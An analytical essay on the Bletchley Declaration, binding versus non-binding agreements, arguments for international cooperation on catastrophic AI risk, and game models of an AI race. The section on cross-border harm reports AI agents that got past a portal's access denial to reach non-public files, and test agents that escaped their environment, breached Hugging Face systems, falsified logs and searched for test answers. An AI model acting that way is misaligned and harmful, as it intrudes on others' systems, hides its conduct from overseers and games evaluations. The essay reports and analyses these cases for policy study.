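# International cooperation on catastrophic AI risk and the limits of non-binding declarations

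## What the Bletchley Declaration says and what non-binding means

The Bletchley Declaration is a political statement on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on it on 1 November 2023, at a summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in England. The declaration imposes no legal duties. The full text is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

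The summit dealt with the most advanced AI models and the catastrophic risks they may bring. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, whether from misuse, accident or AI acting against its operators' intent.

The Bletchley Declaration says that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature, and so are best addressed through international cooperation." The signatories did not specify which risks are international or explain why cooperation is the best way to address them. "Best" still leaves room for national action, and "cooperation" can mean anything from exchanging research papers to a treaty with inspectors. A government that wanted only a yearly meeting could accept the sentence as easily as one that wanted a world regulator.

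### Dangers, promises and omissions

The signatories were most concerned with the "frontier" of AI. An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which developers feed it large amounts of data and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones existing at the time. The declaration refers to "today's most advanced models", which could mean the models of November 2023 or those that exist when someone reads it. Common usage follows the second reading, so the set of frontier models changes as more capable ones appear. The signatories also included some single-purpose systems that could cause comparable harm.

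Training and running such models takes computing power, or compute, most of it from specialised chips in data centres. Chips are physical objects that someone has to make, sell and supply with electricity, so compute is an obvious measure to use in setting a limit on AI development. The declaration contains no such limit and does not mention compute.

The Bletchley Declaration traces the dangers of frontier AI to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second means that an AI system does something its makers did not want and may be unable to stop. The signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. They accepted that the strongest models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and attributed this risk partly to the fact that nobody fully understands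 what these models can do. The declaration also lists many more familiar concerns, such as bias, privacy and fairness.

The signatories resolved to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them, and to build "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each country writes its own. To support this, they promised to back an international network of research on frontier AI safety, to keep talking, and to meet again in 2024. They say that companies at the frontier have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing their systems. They also "encourage" these companies to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities.

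The Bletchley Declaration sets no capability threshold at which a government or company must act, and the only date it gives is the year of the next meeting. It does not require governments to report to each other on what they have done or to let anyone inspect a laboratory or data centre, and it sets no penalty for doing nothing.

Specific phrases in the declaration also protect each state's freedom. "As appropriate" occurs three times and "where appropriate" twice, and two passages tie policy to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The most telling case is the promise on frontier risks, where the governments resolve to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The qualifier applies only to "act", so the governments commit to identifying and understanding the risks but decide for themselves whether to act on them. They also direct their cooperation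 to "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" four times, so they did not have to create a new body.

The countries on the UK government's list are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Russia is not on the list. The European Union took part in its own right. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024.

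Fewer countries took part on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement on the testing of frontier models, lists ten countries and the European Union, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It does not list China. The UK had intended to limit China's role in some way. Meyer (2023) reported in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start* that Britain's deputy prime minister welcomed China's attendance but thought it might not be appropriate for China to join certain sessions among "like-minded countries". The Bletchley Declaration, which more countries joined, made fewer demands of them than the testing statement did.

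### Treaties and political commitments

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. This definition comes from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (Bodansky, 2016) applies it to the 2015 climate agreement. A treaty legally binds its parties to perform it in good faith. A political commitment is a promise between governments without that legal duty. A government that breaks one may lose trust, but breaking it is not in itself a breach of international law.

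Binding and non-binding agreements can be hard to tell apart, and the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on clarifying international law, has taken up the problem. In June 2026, Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the provisional answer of the Commission's drafting committee. It defines a non-binding agreement as one made in writing, between states or international organisations, that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. Whether an agreement is binding depends on what the participants intended. A clause in which they disclaim legal force is "normally sufficient" to show that they intended it to be non-binding, though other clauses may contradict it, such as one that sets up a procedure for settling disputes. Without a disclaimer, lawyers weigh everything together, including the circumstances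 of adoption and what the participants did afterwards. An agreement's title does not decide whether it is binding, and Fife cites a case between Somalia and Kenya in which the International Court of Justice looked beyond the title "memorandum of understanding".

The Bletchley Declaration has no disclaimer, so readers have to infer its legal status from the rest of the text. Treaty lawyers have a fairly settled vocabulary for distinguishing binding from non-binding texts. *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions* (Hill, 2024), a set of slides by a consultant to the British foreign ministry, pairs treaty terms with their non-binding counterparts: "shall" becomes "will", "obligations" become "commitments", "parties" become "participants", and a text comes "into effect" instead of entering "into force". The convention is not universal. The US State Department's Office of Treaty Affairs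 warns that for the United States neither the word "will" nor the title "memorandum of understanding" proves that a document is non-binding.

The Bletchley Declaration is clearly worded as a non-binding text. It never uses "shall" or calls the participating governments parties. It has no clauses on ratification, entry into force or withdrawal, which, in Bodansky's account of the Paris talks, make sense only in a treaty. Its governments "affirm", "welcome", "note", "resolve" and "encourage". The word "must" appears once, in a clause holding that "safety must be considered across the AI lifecycle", which does not specify who must consider it.

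Governments fight over words like "shall" and "should". The last issue negotiators settled at the 2015 Paris climate talks was a drafting error. A provision they had meant as a recommendation said "shall" instead of "should", which would have created a legal duty. But "shall" creates a legal duty only in a treaty. The Copenhagen Accord, the political agreement on climate that preceded Paris, could use "shall" without legally binding anyone.

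A non-binding text can still have legal effects. Courts may use it as evidence of how states understand an earlier treaty, and it can have binding effects within a country's own law. The participants also remain subject to the general rules of international law, whatever the text says.

### Four properties of an agreement

Binding force is only one of the properties that make an agreement strong or weak. Others include precision, verification and enforcement. Precision is how exactly the text specifies the conduct it asks for. Verification is how parties check that others do what they promised. Enforcement means penalizing a party that breaks its promise, or withholding benefits from it. People often confuse these properties, including experts. Bodansky disagrees with Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former president of the American Society of International Law, who wrote that treaties must contain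 enforceable rules with sanctions. The Paris Agreement is a treaty that creates legal obligations but has no enforcement machinery, so by Slaughter's standard it would be little more than a statement of good intentions. Many, perhaps most, international legal agreements have little enforcement machinery.

Slaughter had co-written one of the standard treatments of the distinction, *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000). It ranks agreements on obligation, precision and delegation, which can vary independently. Delegation is the authority that states give to third parties to interpret and apply the rules. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority and makes no provision for inspectors. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is binding and vague.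 The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation in Europe, is explicitly non-binding but moderately precise. Agenda 21, a programme that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on the environment, also has no legal force, but its norms are highly elaborate.

Monitoring and sanctions do not require binding rules either. States can write reporting and review into a non-binding text. They can also punish countries that have broken no law. For example, the Pelly Amendment, an American statute, allows trade sanctions against countries that "diminish the effectiveness" of an international conservation programme, whether or not their conduct is illegal.

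The Bletchley Declaration is low on all four properties, and only one of those results from its being non-binding. The same governments could have listed tests for frontier models, set a date for carrying them out and planned a yearly public report, all without creating any legal obligation. Their choice to leave these out was separate from the choice to make the declaration non-binding, and probably more important.

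States have reasons to make a declaration non-binding. Bodansky argues that legal force may signal stronger commitment and make compliance more likely, but that it can also drive states away or lead them to promise less. How binding agreements have performed in practice is a statistical question. Abbott and colleagues observe that weakly legalised arrangements are common where states dispute the norms and guard their sovereignty closely, which fairly describes AI in 2023.

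An agreement may also acquire these properties later. The Montreal Protocol, with its precise and elaborate rules, followed the vague ozone convention by two years, and a procedure for handling non-compliance came after that. This precedent supports optimism about Bletchley, but Abbott and colleagues take no position on whether agreements generally harden with time. They also give counterexamples. The legal strength of the whaling regime stayed about level, and that of the international monetary system fell when governments moved from fixed to floating exchange rates.

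### Compliance and effectiveness

Even if every signatory did everything it promised at Bletchley, it would still be unclear whether the declaration had achieved anything. A signatory complies when its behaviour matches its promise, whatever the cause, but an agreement is effective only to the extent that it changes what would otherwise have happened.

*How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* uses a climate example to show the gap between compliance and effectiveness. The Kyoto Protocol measures emissions against 1990 levels. Russia's emissions had fallen enormously since then because the Soviet economy had collapsed, so Russia had made its reductions before the treaty required any. In a hypothetical case, a country that emitted 100 units in the base year, emits 65 when it signs, and promises to stay below 100 can raise its emissions by half and still comply. Compliance can also understate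 an agreement's effect. A country that promises to go from 100 to 70 and only gets to 80 has broken its promise, but if it would otherwise have stayed at 100, the agreement cut its emissions by 20 units.

For Bletchley, the first kind of error is the main danger. A promise to act "as appropriate" is very hard to break, so a high rate of compliance would be almost no evidence that the declaration changed what governments did. It is difficult to establish what they did that they would not have done anyway, even for the days around the summit. The British prime minister had recently announced an AI safety institute, a government body to test advanced models and study their risks. The United States announced its own at the summit, in the same week as a presidential order on AI. The meeting and the preparations for it may have contributed to both institutes, but the declaration's wording cannot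 have caused either.

### First reactions

The UK government, which hosted the summit, called the declaration a "landmark agreement" in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Independent observers were less enthusiastic, though many were still favourable. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), head of a Cambridge research programme on AI, found the breadth of consensus heartening but said the test would be the "concrete governance steps that need to follow". Meyer saw few firm commitments but a promising start on a subject that few people had taken seriously a year earlier. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, Robert Trager of Oxford University objected that governments had agreed on principles without a roadmap, and that the voluntary regulation they seemed to favour was "very likely to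 be insufficient". Martha Bennett, an analyst at the advisory firm Forrester, told The Next Web (2023) that the text would have no real impact on how governments regulate AI, and that they would not have agreed to it if it had contained meaningful detail, but she still thought it important that they had signalled a willingness to cooperate. Other critics objected to the focus on catastrophic risk. Lewis Liu, who ran a machine-learning start-up, suspected large AI companies of promoting talk of doom to shut out competitors. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, saw no scientific evidence that AI was on a path to escaping human control, and considered discrimination, job losses and environmental damage more urgent.

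## The argument that AI risks need international cooperation

The Bletchley signatories did not spell out their case for cooperation, but its supporters can use an argument that economists also apply to pollution and overfishing:

1. Harm from frontier AI crosses borders.
2. A developer bears only part of the harm it risks.
3. One state's rules do not reach developers in other states.
4. States that fear falling behind relax their own rules, or never adopt any.
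5. Therefore, states acting alone provide too little safety.

The evidence for these premises is uneven, and the fourth, which matters most for relations between the great powers, is among the hardest to test.

### Harm across borders

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. One of its agents (models that work through tasks on their own, using software tools and the internet) requested information from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal denied the request, the agent got around the restriction and opened non-public files, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.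 OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, in a message to a general inbox. Australia's own systems had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggested that it may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much larger. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. By OpenAI's account, the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, got onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems. The American broadcaster VOA reported that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. To succeed at the test, they searched Hugging Face's datasets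 for the answers, according to a July report in Fortune (2026). Hugging Face caught the intrusion and reported it to the police, but it did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The outside evidence on the July attack is incomplete. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI chose the two research organisations that reviewed the attack, METR and Redwood Research, and asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed warning signs weeks earlier and that its agents had also reached other third-party environments.

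The Australian case, though smaller, is better evidence for the first premise. It shows that an AI system run by a company in one country can enter a foreign government's computers without anyone ordering it to, and that the government may not find out for months. Hugging Face is an American company, so the July attack mainly shows that agents can get out of one firm's test environment and into another firm's systems.

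Neither incident is good evidence about catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, concedes that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a forecast, and even that damage would fall short of mass death or lasting loss of human control.

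Biology is a more direct route to a cross-border catastrophe. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes Amodei's observation that pathogens spread by themselves, while detection, vaccination and treatment require organisation across large populations. If AI helped someone make a pandemic pathogen, borders would do little to contain it. This part of the premise is based on what we know about epidemics, not on the events of 2026.

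### Who bears the harm

A company that releases a dangerous model collects the revenue, but other people suffer most of the damage if something goes wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model three months early earns its developer $10 billion and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion, but the developer can lose no more than everything it owns, say $1 trillion. Its expected loss is therefore $1 billion, so the early release looks worthwhile to the developer.

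Courts can correct some of this by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Amodei wants existing liability rules to stay in force alongside new regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but adds that liability is not enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. In the example above, no court could collect $100 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion. Liability should work better for smaller harms, if the victim can find out who caused them.

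The premise is true, but it supports less than it seems to. Developers do not capture all the benefits of their models either. On these numbers, delaying the release would be a mistake if releasing early brought other people more than $90 billion in benefits, such as earlier cures for diseases. The argument's conclusion is also about states, which bear a much larger share of a global disaster than any company does. If a quarter of the $100 billion in expected damage fell on the United States, roughly its share of the world economy, a government that cared only about its own citizens would already want to stop a release worth $10 billion. An equally selfish government whose country stood to suffer 1% of the damage would let its own developer go ahead. Large states therefore have selfish reasons to regulate catastrophic risk even without an international agreement.

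### The reach of one state's rules

After the Medicare breach, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his government opened an investigation. He could do little about how an American company trains its models. Countries with large markets have more leverage because they can set conditions on what foreign companies sell there, as the European Union does. But such conditions might not have covered the agent that entered the Australian portal, because OpenAI was still training it.

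The United States, by contrast, can regulate its own AI companies without an international agreement. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it, as Fortune (2026) reported. American law could also have required OpenAI to warn Australia promptly.

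The third premise therefore holds for almost every country, but much less so for the United States, which has the most advanced developers. It still applies to the United States when the risk comes from Chinese developers, because the US government has no authority over their safety practices and can only affect them indirectly, for example through export controls on chips.

### Fear of falling behind

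In the invented example, the United States had a selfish reason to stop a release worth $10 billion. That reason disappears if the government believes that the winner of an AI race gains lasting dominance, because an early release then looks worth far more. President Donald Trump seems to believe this. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said when he rejected a slowdown (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter" (quoted in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*).

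Politicians can also cite a rival to justify what they want to do anyway, so their actions are better evidence than their statements. In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Biden had issued in the week of the Bletchley summit, and replaced it with one that made American dominance in AI the goal of policy. That fits the premise, though Trump's dislike of regulation might have been enough to explain it. The 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI are evidence against the premise, since a government in the middle of a race held back its own leading companies. But the restrictions on Anthropic were export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and a government can impose those because of a race.

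Companies describe the same pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI leaders were converging on the view that progress may soon need to slow, but that no single laboratory can risk slowing alone. Yet Anthropic says it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The fourth premise is therefore plausible as a tendency, but the pressure leaves room for some restraint.

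### Regulation at home

Even if states acting alone provide too little safety, cooperation may not be the best remedy. The simplest alternative is for the few countries that host frontier developers to regulate them. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto judges that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate the frontier. If he is right, one American statute would cover much of the danger. Congress could pass it without China's consent, and American courts could enforce it. Some kinds of cooperation also need domestic law first. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the United States and China could warn each other of serious incidents, each would have to make its own companies report them.

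Amodei outlined such a statute in November 2026. As Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported, it would require risk assessments and independent tests, and would let the government block unsafe models. It might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better ones. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban superintelligent AI, meaning AI that exceeds human capabilities.

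The main objection is that national rules may not delay AI development for long enough. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delay from Amodei's waiting period. The estimate uses a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Eli Lifland works, and assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to an AI model. Under these generous assumptions, the rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, though Lifland stresses that both figures are highly uncertain. He believes that making the risk very small would require slowing AI development for many years, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

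Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. The case for domestic regulation alone depends on how long safety research will take, which is disputed. American law may be enough if the research needs a year and the United States is more than a year ahead, but if it needs ten years, China has to slow down too. Nobody knows how long it will take, but an American statute would be useful in either case.

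### A lead over China

A country that wants to slow down without being overtaken can first try to lengthen its lead. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, and he wants to protect that lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against distillation (training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one).

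This strategy may also help diplomacy. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed if the United States has defended its advantage in compute. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly expect a longer lead to allow more time for managing risks and give the United States more leverage in negotiations.

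But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader slows down, and a government that believes the winner takes everything has little reason to. Rivals also react to attempts to stay ahead of them. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether a small advantage in models would turn into military dominance, and whether the United States could control AI powerful enough to provide it.

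There is little evidence on whether a lead makes agreement more likely. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel while the United States was ahead and restricting chip exports, so some agreement is possible under those conditions. But the channel would only carry warnings, and the two governments have not agreed to slow AI development. Buying time is a sound reason to want a lead, but it works only with a commitment to spend that time on safety, which advocates of a lead have not secured from the American government.

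### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way for states to restrain rivals without trusting them. If one state came close to building AI that far surpassed humans in nearly everything, they argue, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. Each government would expect this and hold back from a bid for dominance. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It requires no signed agreement, and it could restrain a government that would cheat on a treaty.

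Governments would find it difficult to know when to strike. Satellites can detect missiles, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one answering customers' questions. A government that misjudged its rival could start a war over an ordinary product, or wait until it was too late. To address this, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose inspections and clearer communication about escalation. Those measures are a form of cooperation, so this kind of deterrence works best between governments that already have some agreement in place.

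Sabotage could also help enforce an agreement. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the AI security firm Gladstone AI, describe a version of this idea in an interview with Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. They expect a deadly AI accident to push the American and Chinese leaders into an emergency deal, and they want the United States to prepare in advance to enforce it. They rule out a formal treaty because the Senate would have to approve it. However, threats against governments would do little to prevent an accident like the one in Australia, where nobody had decided to attack, or to stop a terrorist from using a model already in circulation.

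### Societal resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of a race to superintelligence. They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because institutions take time to adopt it. They think governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They doubt that restricting access to models will work for long, and would rather strengthen defences where attackers do damage, such as email systems and computer networks.

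The Australian breach partly supports the view that countries can reduce AI risks on their own. Australia could have improved the portal's security and monitoring by itself. Better security would have kept the agent out whatever country it came from, and with better monitoring Australia would not have had to wait for a message from OpenAI to learn of the breach.

Resilience is less convincing as a response to fast or irreversible harm. Amodei's point about pathogens applies here, because a vaccine developed during an outbreak comes too late for people who die in the first wave. Countries are also unequally prepared, and an outbreak in a poorly defended country can spread to a well-defended one. Recovery from a permanent loss of human control would be impossible by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such scenarios are too speculative to drive policy, and this is their main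 disagreement with advocates of an international slowdown. Governments can improve their defences without settling the dispute. Fist and colleagues recommend resilience along with diplomacy and research on verification, although they are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm.

### The 2026 calls to slow development

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and that society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not yet ask the government to slow anything. The Decoder's *Frontier AI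 developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* gives their reasoning, which is that no company or country can slow progress alone.

Amodei asked for more in September. He wrote that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models, though they need not stop training them, and he set out three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the other companies.
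- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law may forbid some of these agreements, so he asks for government support.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows.

According to The New Indian Express, the third step has four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on Cold War agreements that capped missile numbers, but nobody yet has a way to measure that speed from outside.

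The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", and in November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as the Daily Sabah reported. At the same meeting the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk".

Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for a United Nations process on verification and a body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race anyway, he thinks the United States should resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

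Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his essay, and a leading company can benefit from rules that slow its competitors. This possible commercial motive is a reason to examine the details of his plan, especially the exemption from competition law. It is a weaker reason to dismiss his warning, because more than a thousand employees of several rival companies had publicly asked for related measures two months earlier.

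### How many states each risk needs

Preventing AI-assisted biological weapons comes closest to requiring cooperation from every state able to train a model that could help make them. If one country allowed the free release of a model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic pathogen, people everywhere could copy it, and restraint in other countries would achieve little. The number of states able to train such a model will also grow as training costs fall.

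Preventing loss of control during automated AI research requires cooperation among fewer countries for now, chiefly the United States and China. The number needed later depends on how long the slowdown lasts. These two governments could manage a pause of several months on their own, but a ten-year pause would give other countries time to catch up, so the two would need to include them.

Accidents like the Medicare breach require cooperation only between the developer's country and the country harmed, and a reporting law in the developer's country might be enough. Safety research by one country can sometimes be enough, if that country finds a method that works and shares it. Governments can deal with much of the bias and unfairness on the Bletchley list under their own laws.

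An agreement among a few states could cover some of the most serious dangers, but most of the people exposed to them would have no say in it. Australia, for example, did not train the agent that entered its health portal, and under an agreement between the United States and China, Australia would still depend on one of them to pass on a warning.

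## Game models and experiments on non-binding pledges

A government that would accept slower AI development has to guess whether its rivals would too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when an unenforced promise would change a government's behaviour. Economists have tested some of the theory's predictions on students playing for small sums of money.

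### A two-state example

Suppose two states each choose whether to race towards more powerful AI or to hold back. All the numbers are invented for illustration. D is the loss each state suffers in a catastrophe.

- If both hold back, each gets 6.
- If one races alone, it has a 90% chance of a prize worth 10 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that hits both states. It can expect 10 × 0.9 − 0.1D, and its restrained rival can expect −0.1D.
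- If both race, the chance of catastrophe rises to 20%, and each state gets 6 if nothing goes wrong. Each can expect 6 × 0.8 − 0.2D.

| Expected payoff | D = 10 | D = 40 | D = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state, if both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A state that races alone | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Its restrained rival | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| Each state, if both race | 2.8 | −3.2 | −5.2 |

At D = 10 the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (8 instead of 6) or races (2.8 instead of −1). So both race and get 2.8 each, although each would get 6 if both held back.

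At D = 40 the game is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A state now prefers to hold back if its rival does (6 instead of 5), but still prefers to race if its rival races (−3.2 instead of −4). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning neither state can gain by changing only its own choice.

Once D exceeds 30, a state would hold back if its rival did. Once D exceeds 48, it would hold back even against a rival that races, so at D = 50 selfish governments would hold back without a declaration.

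A declaration without enforcement can work in the stag hunt. With D = 40, a state does better by holding back if it believes its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. If a joint statement raises that estimate from 30% to 60% on both sides, both switch to holding back, and neither then has a reason to break its word. The confidence required falls from 72% at D = 35 to 17% at D = 45.

In the prisoner's dilemma the same declaration fails, because a government that fully trusts its rival's promise gains most by breaking its own. If the states played the D = 10 game every year, and each threatened to race forever once the other had raced, restraint would be in the interest of any government that valued next year's payoff at least 39% as much as this year's. But that threat is a form of enforcement, and it works only if the states can see each other's violations and will still be rivals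 afterwards. If a race ends in one side's permanent dominance, the loser cannot retaliate.

### Whether to believe a promise

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it does not directly change anyone's payoff, including the sender's. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) sets out the usual tests of whether such talk is credible. A promise is self-committing if the person who makes it would want to keep it once others believe it. It is self-signalling if only someone who means to keep it would want to make it.

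A promise of restraint at D = 40 passes only the test of self-commitment. Even a state that secretly plans to race has a reason to make the promise, since it would get 5 instead of −3.2 if its rival held back. Still, in the experiments that Barrett and Dannenberg review, communication greatly helped people coordinate. It was much less reliable in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where it worked best face to face in small groups.

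Governments may also disagree about D. Suppose one estimates it at 40 and the other at 10. The second will race whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will race too, although it would have kept a promise of mutual restraint. The government with the low estimate also gains by claiming a high one, so a joint declaration's warnings of catastrophe are weak evidence of what a government believes. Trump's remark that fear of AI is a "hoax" is somewhat better evidence of a low estimate, because it gives rivals no reason to hold back. In this model, the Bletchley promise to build a common scientific understanding of the risks could matter more than the promise to act "as appropriate". If the evidence raised both governments' estimates from 10 to 40, restraint would become possible without enforcement.

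The conclusion for D = 50 also depends on the assumption that a second racer makes catastrophe more likely. Suppose instead that the risk stays at 10% whether one state races or both do. A state whose rival races then gets −0.1D if it holds back and 5.4 − 0.1D if it races, so racing is better however large D is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which the winner of a race gains a large advantage and everyone shares the disaster. Its players deploy early as if the risk did not exist, regardless of its size. In the modified two-state example, mutual restraint is still an equilibrium above D = 30, but a government that no longer trusts its rival to hold back does better by racing.

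### The Manhattan Trap

The most direct argument that the real AI race is a stag hunt comes from Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*. They use the name "trust dilemma" for the same game. They start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and put their own survival first. From these beliefs they derive three dangers:

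- Rivals have reason to attack the project, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also argue.
- A system powerful enough to defeat a great power would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and a race leaves less time to learn how to control it.
- Whoever controlled the system inside the winning country could overpower its democratic institutions.

If these dangers are serious enough, both the United States and China would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and each would race only because it expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for mutual racing. A lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0, assuming the table lists the column player's payoff first, the only order that fits their text. With these payoffs, a state would hold back if it saw more than an 11% chance that its rival would too. Katzke and Futerman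 conclude that checks on compliance could be "far from perfect" and still allow cooperation.

The low figure follows from the payoffs Katzke and Futerman chose. In their game, a lone winner gets a fifth of what it would have had under mutual restraint, whereas at D = 40 in the two-state example it gets five-sixths. A government that trusts its own engineers would value winning far more highly. The danger to democracy may also fail to deter decision-makers, since they might expect to hold the power themselves. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states don't want dominance for its own sake, but states that do could face a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument is therefore strongest against a government that accepts all their premises and still wants to race.

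They also give an example of how mistrust can defeat a shared interest in survival. The United States sees a 10% chance that a superintelligence it built would escape control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it considers that equally bad. A US government concerned only with national survival therefore builds one, but it would stop if it could bring its estimate for China below 10%.

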